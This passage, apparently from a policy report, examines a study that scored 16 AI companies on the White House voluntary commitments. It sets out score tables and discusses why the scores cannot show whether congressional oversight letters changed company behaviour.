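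A closer comparison is a 2024 study by Kogen, cited by Wang and colleagues, of an index that has scored telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use to apply pressure. An index has an advantage over most oversight letters because it scores every company on the same questions. When legislators write to only one company, nobody can compare its answer with a competitor's.

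Wang and colleagues did something similar for the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or has a programme to detect insider threats. Then they scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

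The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only that July, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 67% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 75% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | 33% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 50% |
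| Watermarking | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 86% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 67% |

The average score for watermarking is high partly because companies with no audio or image models to watermark got full marks. The average for the security of model weights is given as 17% elsewhere in the same paper. The two figures differ because Palantir's score is listed as zero in one place and 100% in another.

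OpenAI received all three letters in 2024 and still came first, but the letters were mostly about things the study did not measure. The compute pledge and the exit agreements were not part of the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, the source of nearly all the allegations against OpenAI. They did mark OpenAI down on one related point, finding no adequate public evidence that it empowers its trust and safety teams.

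Such scores can go out of date quickly. Google scored 86% for public reporting, but less than three months after the cut-off it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, though Reuters later exposed its rules on "romantic" chatbot conversations. A score based on a company's own publications cannot reveal practices the company keeps private, but Hawley's request for internal documents could.

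The study cannot isolate the effect of the letters. It scores each company only once, at the end of 2024, so it does not show whether OpenAI improved after July. Comparing OpenAI with other companies would not isolate the effect either, because legislators wrote to OpenAI in response to bad press, which could itself have caused any improvement. OpenAI was also bigger and more closely watched than most of the other signatories. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest, which suggests that a company's size and position in the industry affect its score considerably.

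Only one of OpenAI's 25 points is obviously connected to the letters. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI that point for sharing information with the government, because of the August 2024 testing agreement. Without it, OpenAI would have scored 80%. Anthropic earned the same point in the same way, though it received none of the three letters.

Anthropic also voluntarily did much of what the senators had asked OpenAI to do in question 12, publishing a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for such reports when companies make a pledge, for instance after six months, partly to find out whether the pledge changed what the companies did. To find out the same about letters, researchers would need reports from before and after a letter, both for companies that received one and for similar companies that did not. They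 would still have to separate the letter's effect from that of the scandal that prompted it, which may not be possible with so few leading developers to compare.
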